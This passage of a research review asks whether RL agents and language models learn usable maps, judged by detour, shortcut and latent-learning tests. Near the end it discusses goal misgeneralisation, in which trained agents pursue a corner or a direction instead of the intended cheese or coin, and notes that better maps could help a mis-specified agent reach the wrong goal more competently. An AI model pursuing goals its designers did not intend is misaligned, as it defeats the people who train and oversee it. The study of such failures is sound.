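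Information about the agent's route was spread across many units. Before an agent reached the corridor, the overall pattern of activity differed depending on whether it was heading for the gap or for the end of the wall, even when it was in similar places. This difference grew during training. To check that it did not simply reflect changes in behaviour, Liu and Borisyuk fed all the networks the same recorded actions from one agent, and the difference still grew.

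They describe this as coding of the planned route. But in the check with recorded actions, the networks had not chosen the route, and the two routes also differed in direction and in the earlier movements. The activity could therefore reflect the current movement as well as a plan. Silencing the units whose activity differs most between the routes, then testing whether the agent changes its route, would help separate the two.

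### Changes that training did not prepare for

Test suites let researchers give different agents the same problems. Animal-AI is a virtual arena based on tests from animal psychology. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes its main set of 900 tasks, which are divided into ten levels. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) explains that in one level, agents must go around obstacles that partly hide the objects they need. In another, the lights go out for part of the task, so the agent has to keep track of its surroundings without seeing them.

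In an international competition, developers could not see the obstacle tasks before they submitted their agents. This made it harder to succeed by practising the exact problems, although developers could still train agents on obstacles of their own. The tasks differ from Tolman and Honzik's detour test because the barrier is there from the start, so the agent must find a way round it but does not have to give up a learned route. Success would show skill with obstacles, which an agent might have without remembering the layout of any particular place.

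In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) present a set of small grid worlds that change after the agent has learned its task. They call a change a barrier if it makes the best solution longer, a shortcut if it makes it shorter, and a delta if the length stays the same. These terms cover more than blocked paths and new openings. For example, a door that now needs two keys is a barrier, and one that no longer needs a key is a shortcut.

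NovGrid includes several measures of how an agent responds to a changed world. One is its performance before it has adapted, compared with that of an agent that moves at random. Another is its performance after a single episode, and a third is the number of steps it needs before its performance settles again. The first two are closest to a probe trial, while the third mostly measures relearning.

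In a demonstration, Balloch and colleagues used PPO, a common method that learns a policy without a model of the world, to train an agent to open a door with one of two keys. After 500,000 steps, they made only the other key work. Before adapting, the agent did only slightly better than random. Its performance took about 300,000 more steps to settle, and its final reward was lower than before the change. The keys had never changed during training, so nothing had taught the agent that a key might stop working.

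*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) compared PPO with two agents that learn a model of the world. The maze had a short route across lava and a longer route around it. In the shortcut test, the lava was deadly during training and then became harmless, and the barrier test reversed this order.

One of the two, DreamerV2, trains a neural network to predict what will happen and improves its policy on imagined experience, much as a Dyna agent does. The other, WorldCloner, learns explicit rules about what each action does. When a prediction fails, it revises the rule and uses the new rules to simulate practice. It receives the types, colours and positions of objects directly, which makes such rules easier to learn. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, reports the results:

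| Agent | Lava becomes harmless (shortcut) | Lava becomes deadly (barrier) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Adapts more slowly than WorldCloner | Adapts slowest and does not reach full performance |
| DreamerV2 | Never finds the shortcut | Adapts fully, as fast as WorldCloner |
| WorldCloner | Adapts fastest | Adapts fully, as fast as DreamerV2 |

DreamerV2's failure resembles that of ordinary Dyna-Q in Sutton's shortcut maze, because the old route still works in both tasks. Harmless lava also looks the same as deadly lava, so an agent whose model had correctly recorded that the lava was deadly had a good reason to avoid it. This failure is therefore not evidence that the agent lacked a map.

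A learned model can also be inaccurate away from the agent's usual route. As an agent improves, it collects most of its experience along the best route, so its model may get worse elsewhere or never become accurate there. Balloch compares this to a commuter who has settled on one way to work and knows little of the rest of the city, so their mental map is of little help if that road closes. He addresses this by choosing separate training data for the model and the policy. In his tests, agents trained this way adapted better than Dreamer agents.

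More exploration helps only sometimes. Balloch also compared plain PPO with ten versions of it that used different exploration methods. After lava became harmless, some agents found the shortcut and others never did. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, had adapted well to several other changes but failed here. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning a range of distinct behaviours, did best with an overall score of 0.970, but plain PPO came very close at 0.966.

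The number of steps until performance settles is a misleading measure in this test. Six of the eleven agents tied for the best result, about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. Two of the six used exploration methods that Balloch lists as failing to find the shortcut consistently. An agent that ignores the shortcut keeps its old level of reward, so its performance can appear to settle immediately, as if it had quickly learned the new route.

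The agents usually took much longer to adapt to barriers. In one test with a new barrier, the fastest exploration method needed 414,000 steps on average and plain PPO 648,000. These agents were relearning a route by updating their weights. Banino and colleagues' grid agent used new openings within a 90-second episode with its weights frozen. But it had practised with changing doors and had a position signal, while the NovGrid agents had trained in a world that stayed the same, so the comparison does not show which kind of network is better at detours.

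It is also unclear how well agents with learned world models can use a shortcut once they have learned about it. Two such agents failed to adapt to a changed reward in a version of van Seijen and colleagues' two-goal maze. To test shortcut use, an experimenter could let DreamerV2 or a newer agent cross the harmless lava before a probe trial.

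## Do language models plan around blocked and new paths?

Language models have handled blocked and new paths in some tests and failed badly in others, and much of the difference comes from how they learned the layout. An experimenter can describe the maze in the prompt, train a model from scratch on sequences of moves, or let an existing model explore as an agent. The first method tests only whether the model can use a layout it is given. The other two also require the model to learn the layout, either from the sequences of moves or by exploring.

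### A maze described in words

The prompts about a lobby and six rooms come from CogEval, an evaluation that Momennejad and colleagues ran in 2023. They gave eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, planning tasks on six layouts. Some layouts were simple lines or trees, and others were dense clusters with few links between them. The points in a layout could be rooms, people who know each other, or related objects.

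In the shortcut and detour prompts described earlier, a new room 7 leads to the money. Other versions let the model teleport. In one shortcut prompt, a portal appears in the lobby, and the model should name the room with the most money. In one detour prompt, the usual door is shut, but rooms 7, 8 and 9 now form a chain, and the model can teleport from room 9 to any other room. It should therefore choose room 7 from the lobby.

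GPT-4's average scores over the layouts were as follows, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 |
| Goal two steps away | 0.82 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 |
| Long paths, up to the greatest distance in the layout | 0.47 |
| Detour | 0.55 |
| Detour with teleporting | 0.47 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 |
| Shortcut, with a prompt to reason step by step | 1.00 |
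| Shortcut with teleporting | 0.54 |
| Shortcut with teleporting and a prompt to reason | 0.50 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 |

The lobby has three doors once room 7 appears in the six-room prompt, so picking one at random would be right a third of the time. That makes a score of 0.56 on shortcuts less impressive. The perfect score with a reasoning prompt is more impressive, and GPT-3.5 achieved it too. But the older davinci-003 scored only 0.09 with the same kind of prompt, and reasoning did not improve GPT-4's score when the shortcut involved teleporting.

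GPT-4 could correctly list which places were connected, but in the clustered layouts it invented connections, took needlessly long paths, or went in loops. When Momennejad and colleagues asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others. Instructions to search the layout systematically helped in some cases but not others.

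Momennejad and colleagues concluded that these models had no planning ability "out of the box". In the small mazes, the prompt describes every path from start to finish, so a model can answer by changing one step in a route it has just read. Performance fell most in the clustered layouts, where the prompt gives only single links and the model has to join them itself.

The models never learned these mazes by exploring. In the original human experiments, participants went through the states one at a time, and the experimenters tested them only after they had shown signs of learning. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge the difference but point out that their models still had to identify the goal and work out how to reach it. This is a fair defence of CogEval as a test of planning, but a pass cannot count as latent learning because the model had no chance to learn the maze before it learned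 about the money.

### Newer models on described mazes

CogEval's scores are out of date. GPT-4 normally answered straight away, but developers have since trained reasoning models to write out long chains of steps first. Results for models from 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on how the experimenter presents the maze and how much the model writes before answering.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) compares four models on finding the shortest path through a maze. With only the task instructions, most failed, whether they received the maze as a list of adjoining cells or as a drawing made of text characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat did especially badly. All four improved considerably when the prompt told them to work out the maze's structure and think about the path. With that prompt, three of them did much better with the list than with the drawing, although both described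 the same maze.

In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), models had to solve mazes shown as pictures. They turned the picture into a grid of text, then tried paths in writing, one step at a time. This could take thousands of tokens, and a model gave up when the path was too long to write within its token limit. The paper therefore argues that high accuracy on these mazes is not evidence of visual planning.

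A language model that tries out paths on a correct grid is still doing model-based planning, however laboriously. This kind of search should also cope with a detour, because the model only has to mark one more cell as blocked. Its main weakness is that a larger maze has many more paths to try.

*GraphWalk* (2026) reports much worse results. With the whole maze in the prompt, seven OpenAI models failed to find valid paths even in small mazes. They often jumped between cells that were not adjacent or stepped into walls. Two of the models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were reasoning models from 2025, so training a model to reason did not guarantee success. Each model attempted only ten mazes. Differences in format or in the length of the reasoning might explain the worse results.

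These three sets of tasks measure planning in a maze that stays the same. None of them blocks a route the model has already used, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model would abandon that route once it was blocked. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the low scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

### Single links, joined when needed

Language models may store links one by one and join them only when a question requires it, which would explain why GPT-4 can list the right links and still produce the wrong path. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of storage inside 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a relation that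 followed from them. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

A language model produces internal activity for each word it reads, and earlier words can affect how it processes later ones only through this activity. Qin and colleagues recorded the activity from two prompts, spliced parts of the recordings together into what they call a mosaic, and asked the model a question.

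In one mosaic, they started with the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol and replaced the activity for the first "Beth" with the activity for "Eve" from a prompt about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, although neither prompt had said so. Eve's activity had evidently carried her name and her position in the chain, but not the fact that her mother was Daisy. The two parts appeared to combine by simple addition:

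$$\mathbf{a}(n,s)\approx\phi_{\text{name}}(n)+\phi_{\text{sym}}(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(n,s)$ is the activity for name $n$ in position $s$, $\phi_{\text{name}}$ is the part that depends on the name, and $\phi_{\text{sym}}$ is the part that depends on the position. To test this, Qin and colleagues used one set of names to calculate the difference between two positions, then applied that difference to another set. The models then behaved as if two people had swapped places in the family.

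Qin and colleagues used another mosaic to test when the models join links together. In the first prompt, Carol was again Alice's granddaughter. The second read "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", so Carol was Alice's sister. They copied the activity for the end of the second prompt, including "Carol", into the first. The model should then have answered "sister" if it had already worked out how Carol was related to Alice, or "granddaughter" if it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol.

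The models mostly answered as if they kept the links separate. In this respect they resemble the planner in the seven-room ring more than a learned successor table. Most exceptions came from family trees, where some answers shifted towards the relation in the second prompt, so the models do join some links in advance.

Qin and colleagues also planted a false memory in one direction only. After they edited a small part of a model's stored activity, it still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. No consistent family tree could produce both answers. This suggests testing whether a language model knows that a passage is blocked by asking about it from both sides.

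The experiments used only two links at a time and never changed a link after the model had used it. They show that these models store information in a form suited to planning a detour. Joining a long chain of links is a separate task, and Qin and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may help by giving the model more room to do it.

### Learning Manhattan from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns. The models had to predict the next turn without ever seeing the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

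Vafa and colleagues trained separate models on the shortest routes between real taxi pickups and drop-offs, on shortest routes varied slightly to imitate traffic, and on random walks. On new trips, between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were valid. For the model trained on shortest routes, 97% were also the shortest possible.

To test detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a model's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination within the limit on moves. When they chose the replacements at random, the models completed these percentages of trips:

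| Training routes | No turns replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Varied shortest routes | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A harder version of the test replaced turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. With 1% of turns replaced, the model trained on shortest routes completed 66% of trips. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. If the test trips were similar in length, about 68% of them ($0.99^{38}$) would have had no replacements, so a single forced turn was probably enough to make most trips fail. The model trained on random walks did much better, but completed only 51% of trips when 75% of turns were replaced.

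Model size cannot explain this difference, because the models trained on random walks and on varied shortest routes both had 1.5 billion parameters. The model trained on varied shortest routes also did no better than the much smaller model trained on shortest routes. The amount of data may have contributed, since the random-walk model had about three times as many training routes as the other large model.

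The experimenters pushed the taxi off its route but never closed a street, so the test measures whether the model can find its way from a place it did not plan to visit. This is not quite a detour test in Tolman's sense, because the model did not have to remember a barrier.

### The street map that the routes implied

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added false streets only when the real ones could not account for a route. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have had to pass over others. For comparison, they took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone could not explain the model's map.

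They also measured whether a model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. Suppose the turn sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Exactly the same continuations should then be possible after both. If $L(s)$ is the set of continuations to which the model gives a reasonable probability after $s$, the disagreements are

$$B(s_1,s_2)=\{x\in L(s_1)\setminus L(s_2):\text{every shorter beginning of }x\text{ is in both sets}\}$$

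For a model with a perfect map, $B$ would be empty. The random-walk model passed this "compression" test for only about half the places, and the models trained on shortest and varied shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05. Yet nearly all the next turns these three models chose were legal. Checking one turn at a time is a weak test because many intersections allow the same turns, so a model can track its position incorrectly and still choose a legal turn.

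Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was very far from recovering the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's internal activity in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion. From that activity, they could identify 99.6% of the testable intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they added the pattern for an intersection and then gave the model a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets.

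Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. They took a taxi at intersection $X$, one move from its destination, and changed the internal activity $h$ so that the model would treat it as being at another neighbouring intersection, $T$:

$$h\leftarrow h+1.5\,u_T-1.5\,u_X$$

Here $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the average patterns for the two intersections, minus the average over all intersections. In 200 test cases, the model chose the turn that led from $T$ to the destination 93% of the time. It never did so without the change, and it did so 8% of the time when Beckmann and colleagues used patterns for random intersections instead.

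The model also represented the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this "goal compass", the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. It therefore combined a map with information about the destination's direction, somewhat like the grid-cell model by Edvardsen and colleagues.

The model can make mistakes despite having a good map because its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. When the signal for the taxi's current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happened most on long trips when the taxi was still far from the destination. Such trips were rare in training, where routes typically started nine moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test used to draw the map.

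When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the model's correct position after every move, the share of routes without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In their version of the hardest detour test, completed trips rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of position explains some of the failures, but over a quarter of the detour trips still failed. The compression score also improved, from 0.52 to 0.69. In the pairs of routes they inspected, the model had placed both routes at the same intersection even when it failed the compression test, so a model can fail that test for reasons other than a bad map.

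For the models trained on shortest routes, the newer analysis supports Vafa and colleagues. Only 12.7% of intersections could be reliably identified from the smaller model's internal activity, and that model completed none of the detour trips. Both models had a working goal compass, which may be enough for an ordinary trip but not for finding the way from an unfamiliar position.

Even if the random-walk model had a good map of the usual streets, it might not be able to keep track of a closed one. No streets closed during its training, so nothing required it to learn to record closures, just as nothing would require this of a reinforcement learning agent trained in an unchanging maze.

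### Random walks and shortest paths in small grids

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training more closely in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*. They trained small language models on 4-by-4 grids of places with random two-letter names. The names changed from grid to grid, so a model could not memorise one map in its weights and had to infer each layout from the walk in its input.

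The foraging model learned to predict the next steps of random walks. A second model read a walk that visited every place exactly once and then had to give the shortest path between two of those places. Baumgartner and colleagues made a third by training the second further on shortest paths, this time giving it random walks of 10 to 50 steps to read.

| Test | Foraging model | Shortest paths after complete walks | Shortest paths after further training with random walks |
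|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of task | Over 96% correct after 30 steps | 100% | Over 97% |
| 5 by 5 grid | 98.3% of next steps correct | 3.6% of straight paths from edge to edge | 78% of straight paths from edge to edge, 42.2% of all paths |
| Returning to the start after visiting every place | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

The foraging model generalised better, but its task was also easier. It could choose any valid next step, while the other two had to find a complete shortest path to a particular goal. The results on the larger grid alone therefore cannot show that random walks produce better maps.

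The tests with loops are more informative about what the foraging model had learned. The model read a sequence such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST" and had to predict the next place, aa. To find where it kept the information it needed, Baumgartner and colleagues erased its internal activity for all the earlier direction words, one layer at a time. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, erasing this activity in the early layers brought accuracy close to zero, but erasing it from layer 8 of 12 onwards made no difference. By then, the model had apparently combined the directions into a record of position and no longer needed them.

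A simple calculation on the activity at layer 8 recovered each place's coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. When a move was followed by its reverse, erasing the directions made no difference by layer 2. The model seems to have had both a simple rule for reversing its last move and a more general way of tracking position.

The models trained on shortest paths showed no such switch. Their accuracy recovered only gradually as Baumgartner and colleagues erased the directions in progressively later layers, so they kept relying on the individual moves throughout the network. Further training with random walks made the third model much better on larger grids but did not change this reliance, so it improved on new problems without using the same internal method as the foraging model.

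These experiments included no blocked paths. The foraging model could close a loop by calculating that its moves cancelled out, much as an animal can find its way home by tracking its movements. Its training grids connected every pair of neighbouring places, so it did not need to record connections separately from positions. If an experimenter put a wall between two neighbouring places, their coordinates might lead the model to predict a move through it. Testing this would show whether the "cognitive map" records which places are connected as well as where they are.

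### Exploring before the question

A language model exploring as an agent has to learn the layout before it can use it to plan. An early study, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024), instead showed models a recorded walkthrough that took a roundabout route to a goal, then asked them to find a shorter route that the walkthrough had not used. GPT-4o scored 6.4 out of 100 for path efficiency with first-person images and 26.6 with a text map of its immediate surroundings.

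But GPT-4o did almost as badly when it only had to retrace a route it had just seen, with scores of 6.6 and 27.5. It had not learned the surroundings well enough for the shortcut test to be fair. The low scores show that models from 2024 struggled to navigate from a walkthrough, but they are weak evidence about the models' ability to find shortcuts.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, let newer models explore for themselves. The models had up to 20 steps to look around three connected rooms containing 12 objects, which they saw as either text descriptions or images. Their only task was to learn the layout. They then answered questions about where things were and what they would see from other positions. To separate exploring from reasoning, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a record of a simple program's thorough exploration.

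| Percentage score | Text, own exploration | Text, program's record | Images, own exploration | Images, program's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 43.1 |
| People | 86.7 | Not tested | 96.4 | Not tested |

All three models did better with the program's record, so part of their difficulty was deciding where to look. GPT-5.2 tended to rush through each new door before it had finished looking around the room. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro a correct map, both scored about 95%, whether the world was text or images. They could use a good map much better than they could build one. (The human scores come from only three people, who each explored five scenes of each kind.)

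This resembles a latent learning test because the questions came after exploration, as the goals did for the coding assistants on the virtual island. However, learning the layout was the models' explicit task, and answering a question about it differs from choosing a route.

Zhang and colleagues also moved or turned four objects and let the models explore again. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro identified nearly all the changes. With images, they scored 68.0% and 82.5% for identifying objects that had moved, and only 14.3% and 23.9% for those that had turned. To measure whether a model clung to an object's old position, the researchers calculated

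$$s=\frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{b}_{\text{new}}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The vectors $\mathbf{b}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{new}}$ are the positions the model gave before and after exploring again. The vectors $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ run from the object's true new position to $\mathbf{b}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{new}}$ respectively, and $\sigma$ is the model's usual error for objects that have not moved. The score is high if the model's answer has barely changed and the remaining error points towards the old position. It averaged 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 14.4% for Gemini 3 Pro with images, compared with 12.5% and 5.7% with text.

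Models that keep relying on an object's old position may also keep relying on old routes. But the models were much worse at recognising which way an object faced, so they may have repeated old answers about its direction only because they could not see that it had changed.

Some newer tests do change the route. *UrbanGround* (2026) includes a task in which a road closes while an agent travels through a simulated city. The agent receives a notice of the closure and has instructions to open the map and plan a way round. This tests whether the agent can replan when told to, but not whether it would notice a barrier and give up a familiar route without help.

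*MemTransfer* (2026) comes closer to a classic detour test. Its agents had memories of four demonstrations of each task, but started from a new place and found part of the demonstrated route blocked. Agents that kept full records or could recall past episodes still did better than agents with only short-term memory, so old experience remained useful even though part of it was wrong. But these agents succeeded in only around 30% of the runs in which they tried to enter a blocked cell. The agents that recalled past episodes succeeded more often overall than those with full records, but recovered no better after trying a blocked cell, so an overall success rate can hide poor recovery.

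## What does passing or failing show about maps and goals?

With good controls, a pass is strong evidence that an agent has learned something about the layout. It is weaker evidence that the agent looks ahead when it chooses, and it shows little about which goal the agent is pursuing. A failure is harder to interpret, because an agent with a good map can still fail.

### From a pass to a map

Suppose an agent passes a detour test. The argument that it has a map rests on four premises:

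1. On the probe trial, the agent chose correctly because of something it had learned about this maze.
2. It had not practised the correct choice since the change.
3. To choose correctly, it had to combine what it found at the changed place with what it knew about how to get there.
4. An agent that can do this has stored how places connect, in a form it can use for routes and goals it never practised.

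The controls described earlier can support premise 1. A properly timed probe trial establishes premise 2, although an agent trained in many changing mazes may have practised the same kind of choice elsewhere. Premise 3 is false if the agent can simply head towards the goal.

Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. An agent with a learned successor representation can pass a latent learning test and then fail a detour test in the same maze. The premise also depends on what counts as a map. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the related term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, since researchers use it for predictors of the next state, video generators and learned simulators. "Map" could mean information that an observer can extract from the agent's choices, or a set of connections that the agent searches before it moves. Passing is much better evidence for the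 first kind of map than for the second.

### Why general agents need a model

The best argument that an agent has a map comes from a theorem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of what its actions do, whatever its architecture or training method.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other and always knows which state it is in, and the transition probabilities never change. Given the same goal and history, it always takes the same action. A goal can require up to $n$ sub-goals in order, such as "reach the key, then the door", and can include alternatives, such as "do this or that". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best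 possible chance, where $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate.

An observer can then estimate every transition probability from the agent's choices alone. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, the error is limited to

$$|\hat{P}-P|\leq\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of attempts. The agent first turns left or right, then tries the door ten times. If it turned left, it succeeds when the door opens at most $k$ times. If it turned right, it succeeds when the door opens more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 6, the probability that the door opens at most 6 times is 0.35, so a perfect agent turns right. When $k$ is 7, the probability that it opens at most 7 times is 0.62, so the agent turns left. An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens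 about 70% of the time.

In an ordinary maze, each move either always works or never does, so $P$ is 1 or 0 and the maximum error is zero. If one alternative is certain and the other impossible, any agent with a failure rate below 100% must choose the certain one. The choices of an agent that met these conditions in the seven-room ring would therefore reveal exactly which passages were open.

Real agents rarely meet such strict conditions. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, where every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and that error fell as the agents learned to reach goals with more steps.

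### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about new goals in an unchanged environment, so it applies more naturally to latent learning than to detours and shortcuts, which change the transitions. Richens and colleagues compare it with an earlier theorem about agents that adapt to changed environments, and conclude that such adaptation takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

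Passing a single latent learning test also shows far less competence than the theorem requires. The proof assumes that the agent does well on a whole set of either-or goals, some of which take several steps to reach. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues showed that an agent whose goals all lie one move away need not have learned a model, even if it is perfect at reaching them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot fully observe their state. However, the optimal agent in the proof for hidden states moves at random after its first action, which works because its goals have no deadline and it will eventually reach the right places. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if agents are penalized for taking longer. Detour and shortcut tests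 reward quick routes, so the theorem does not carry over to them directly.

Richens and colleagues also say they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent in the seven-room ring could simply store the best first turn for every pair of start and goal, which makes 42 entries. It would have no list of connections, but an observer could reconstruct one from the entries. For example, the agent turns clockwise from S to reach A, B or G, and clockwise from A to reach B or G, so A must be the room next to S. If the passage from B to G closes, 12 of the 42 entries become wrong, whereas a planner has only one connection to correct. The agent could therefore find any room in the unchanged ring but would fail a detour test.

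Even a habit contains some information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures this information as $n \log m$ bits for an optimal policy in a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions. For the ring, with two moves in each room, this is seven bits. A table listing the best turn for each room would contain all seven, so the amount of information in a policy does not show whether the agent has a usable map.

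A map may also be accurate in some places and wrong in others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed level once goals can be arbitrarily long. They therefore test one transition at a time, using either-or goals like those about the stiff door. A transition passes if the agent's choices fit the transition's true probability, which the tester has to know.

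Lu and colleagues tried this in a maze with 625 states. They built an agent's model from limited random exploration and let the agent plan with it. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had not passed, it often got stuck in loops. Because they had given the agent its model, the experiment shows that the method can find the reliable parts of a model, but not that other agents have one. Passing a detour test is likewise evidence only about the connections the agent needed for that choice.

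### Passing with partly cached knowledge

The strongest argument against inferring a map from a pass is that agents can pass without planning at the moment of choice. Researchers have long taken a correct choice on the first trial after a change as evidence of an internal model. Russek and colleagues questioned this inference. Their simulated agents could pass latent learning with a successor table, and could pass all three of the study's tests with enough replay.

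At the start of a probe trial, Dyna-Q picks the action with the higher stored value, just as a habit agent does. Replay has already corrected that value, so an experimenter who watches only the probe trial cannot distinguish Dyna-Q from a planner. If the probe trial came immediately after the agent's visit to the barrier, with no time for replay, Dyna-Q would fail but a planner would still pass.

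But an agent that uses replay still needs a map. Dyna-Q can replay the right moves only if it has kept a model or a record of where they lead. Passing a test with a detour several moves from the start is therefore still evidence that the agent stored single connections and joined them at some point before it chose. This is better evidence of a map than latent learning, because an agent can show latent learning with a successor table, which contains expected visits instead of single connections.

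This conclusion also assumes that the agent uses one of the known algorithms. A large network may have learned another way to pass, particularly if it trained on similar mazes.

### What a failure leaves open

A failure is good evidence that the agent lacks a usable map if the controls described earlier have ruled out the other obvious causes. If the agent still walks into the barrier in many different mazes, it probably has not learned how the routes connect.

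An agent that fails may still have a map that it does not consult or cannot search properly. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure can miss knowledge when the agent makes planning errors, although a study of the network's internal activity might still find it. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail their test, because either the model or the planning could be at fault. One way to check for unused knowledge is to give a copy of the agent a different goal that requires the same connections. If the copy reaches that goal directly from a start it has not practised, the original agent probably knew the connections but did not use them in the first test.

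An agent may also have no reason to change its route, either because it has never seen the new opening or because it doubts that the opening will last. In the nine-room maze, the old left-hand route is worth 0.73. Going right is worth 0.81 if the new door is still open, but 0.66 if it has closed again. An agent that gives the door less than a 47% chance of being open should keep going left, even if its map is perfect.

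Similar doubts can make an agent fail a detour test. Going left is worth 0.73 if the barrier has gone and 0.53 if it has not, compared with 0.66 for going right. An agent should go left again if it thinks there is more than a 63% chance that the barrier has gone. Experience in other mazes where barriers and openings stay put would rule out this explanation for failure, as would a larger difference in length between the routes.

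### Good routes to the wrong place

An agent can navigate well and still pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese in computer-generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

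The agent could find the corner in mazes it had never seen, so it had not just memorised a sequence of turns. But it was heading for the corner rather than the cheese. This is goal misgeneralisation, the same fault as in the coin game described earlier. A detour test with the cheese still in the corner would not reveal this fault.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term in its title only when the agent can reach the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise, the agent might go to the wrong place because it can't reach the right one.

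To separate a wrong goal from a habit, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it was following some fixed policy $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or policy. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal, both when it went to the right place and when it went to the place where the goal used to be. For an agent that had memorised one path and got stuck when started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The method can also compare possible goals, but only if they would lead the agent along different paths. It quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

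Changing the layout can make two possible goals lead to different behaviour. The coin agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall. But the part of its network that estimated future reward gave the highest value to the position just before the wall, so different parts of one network can correspond to different targets.

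The coin agent was much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, a better map of transitions could help it reach the wrong goal more competently.

### Opening a path past the waypoint

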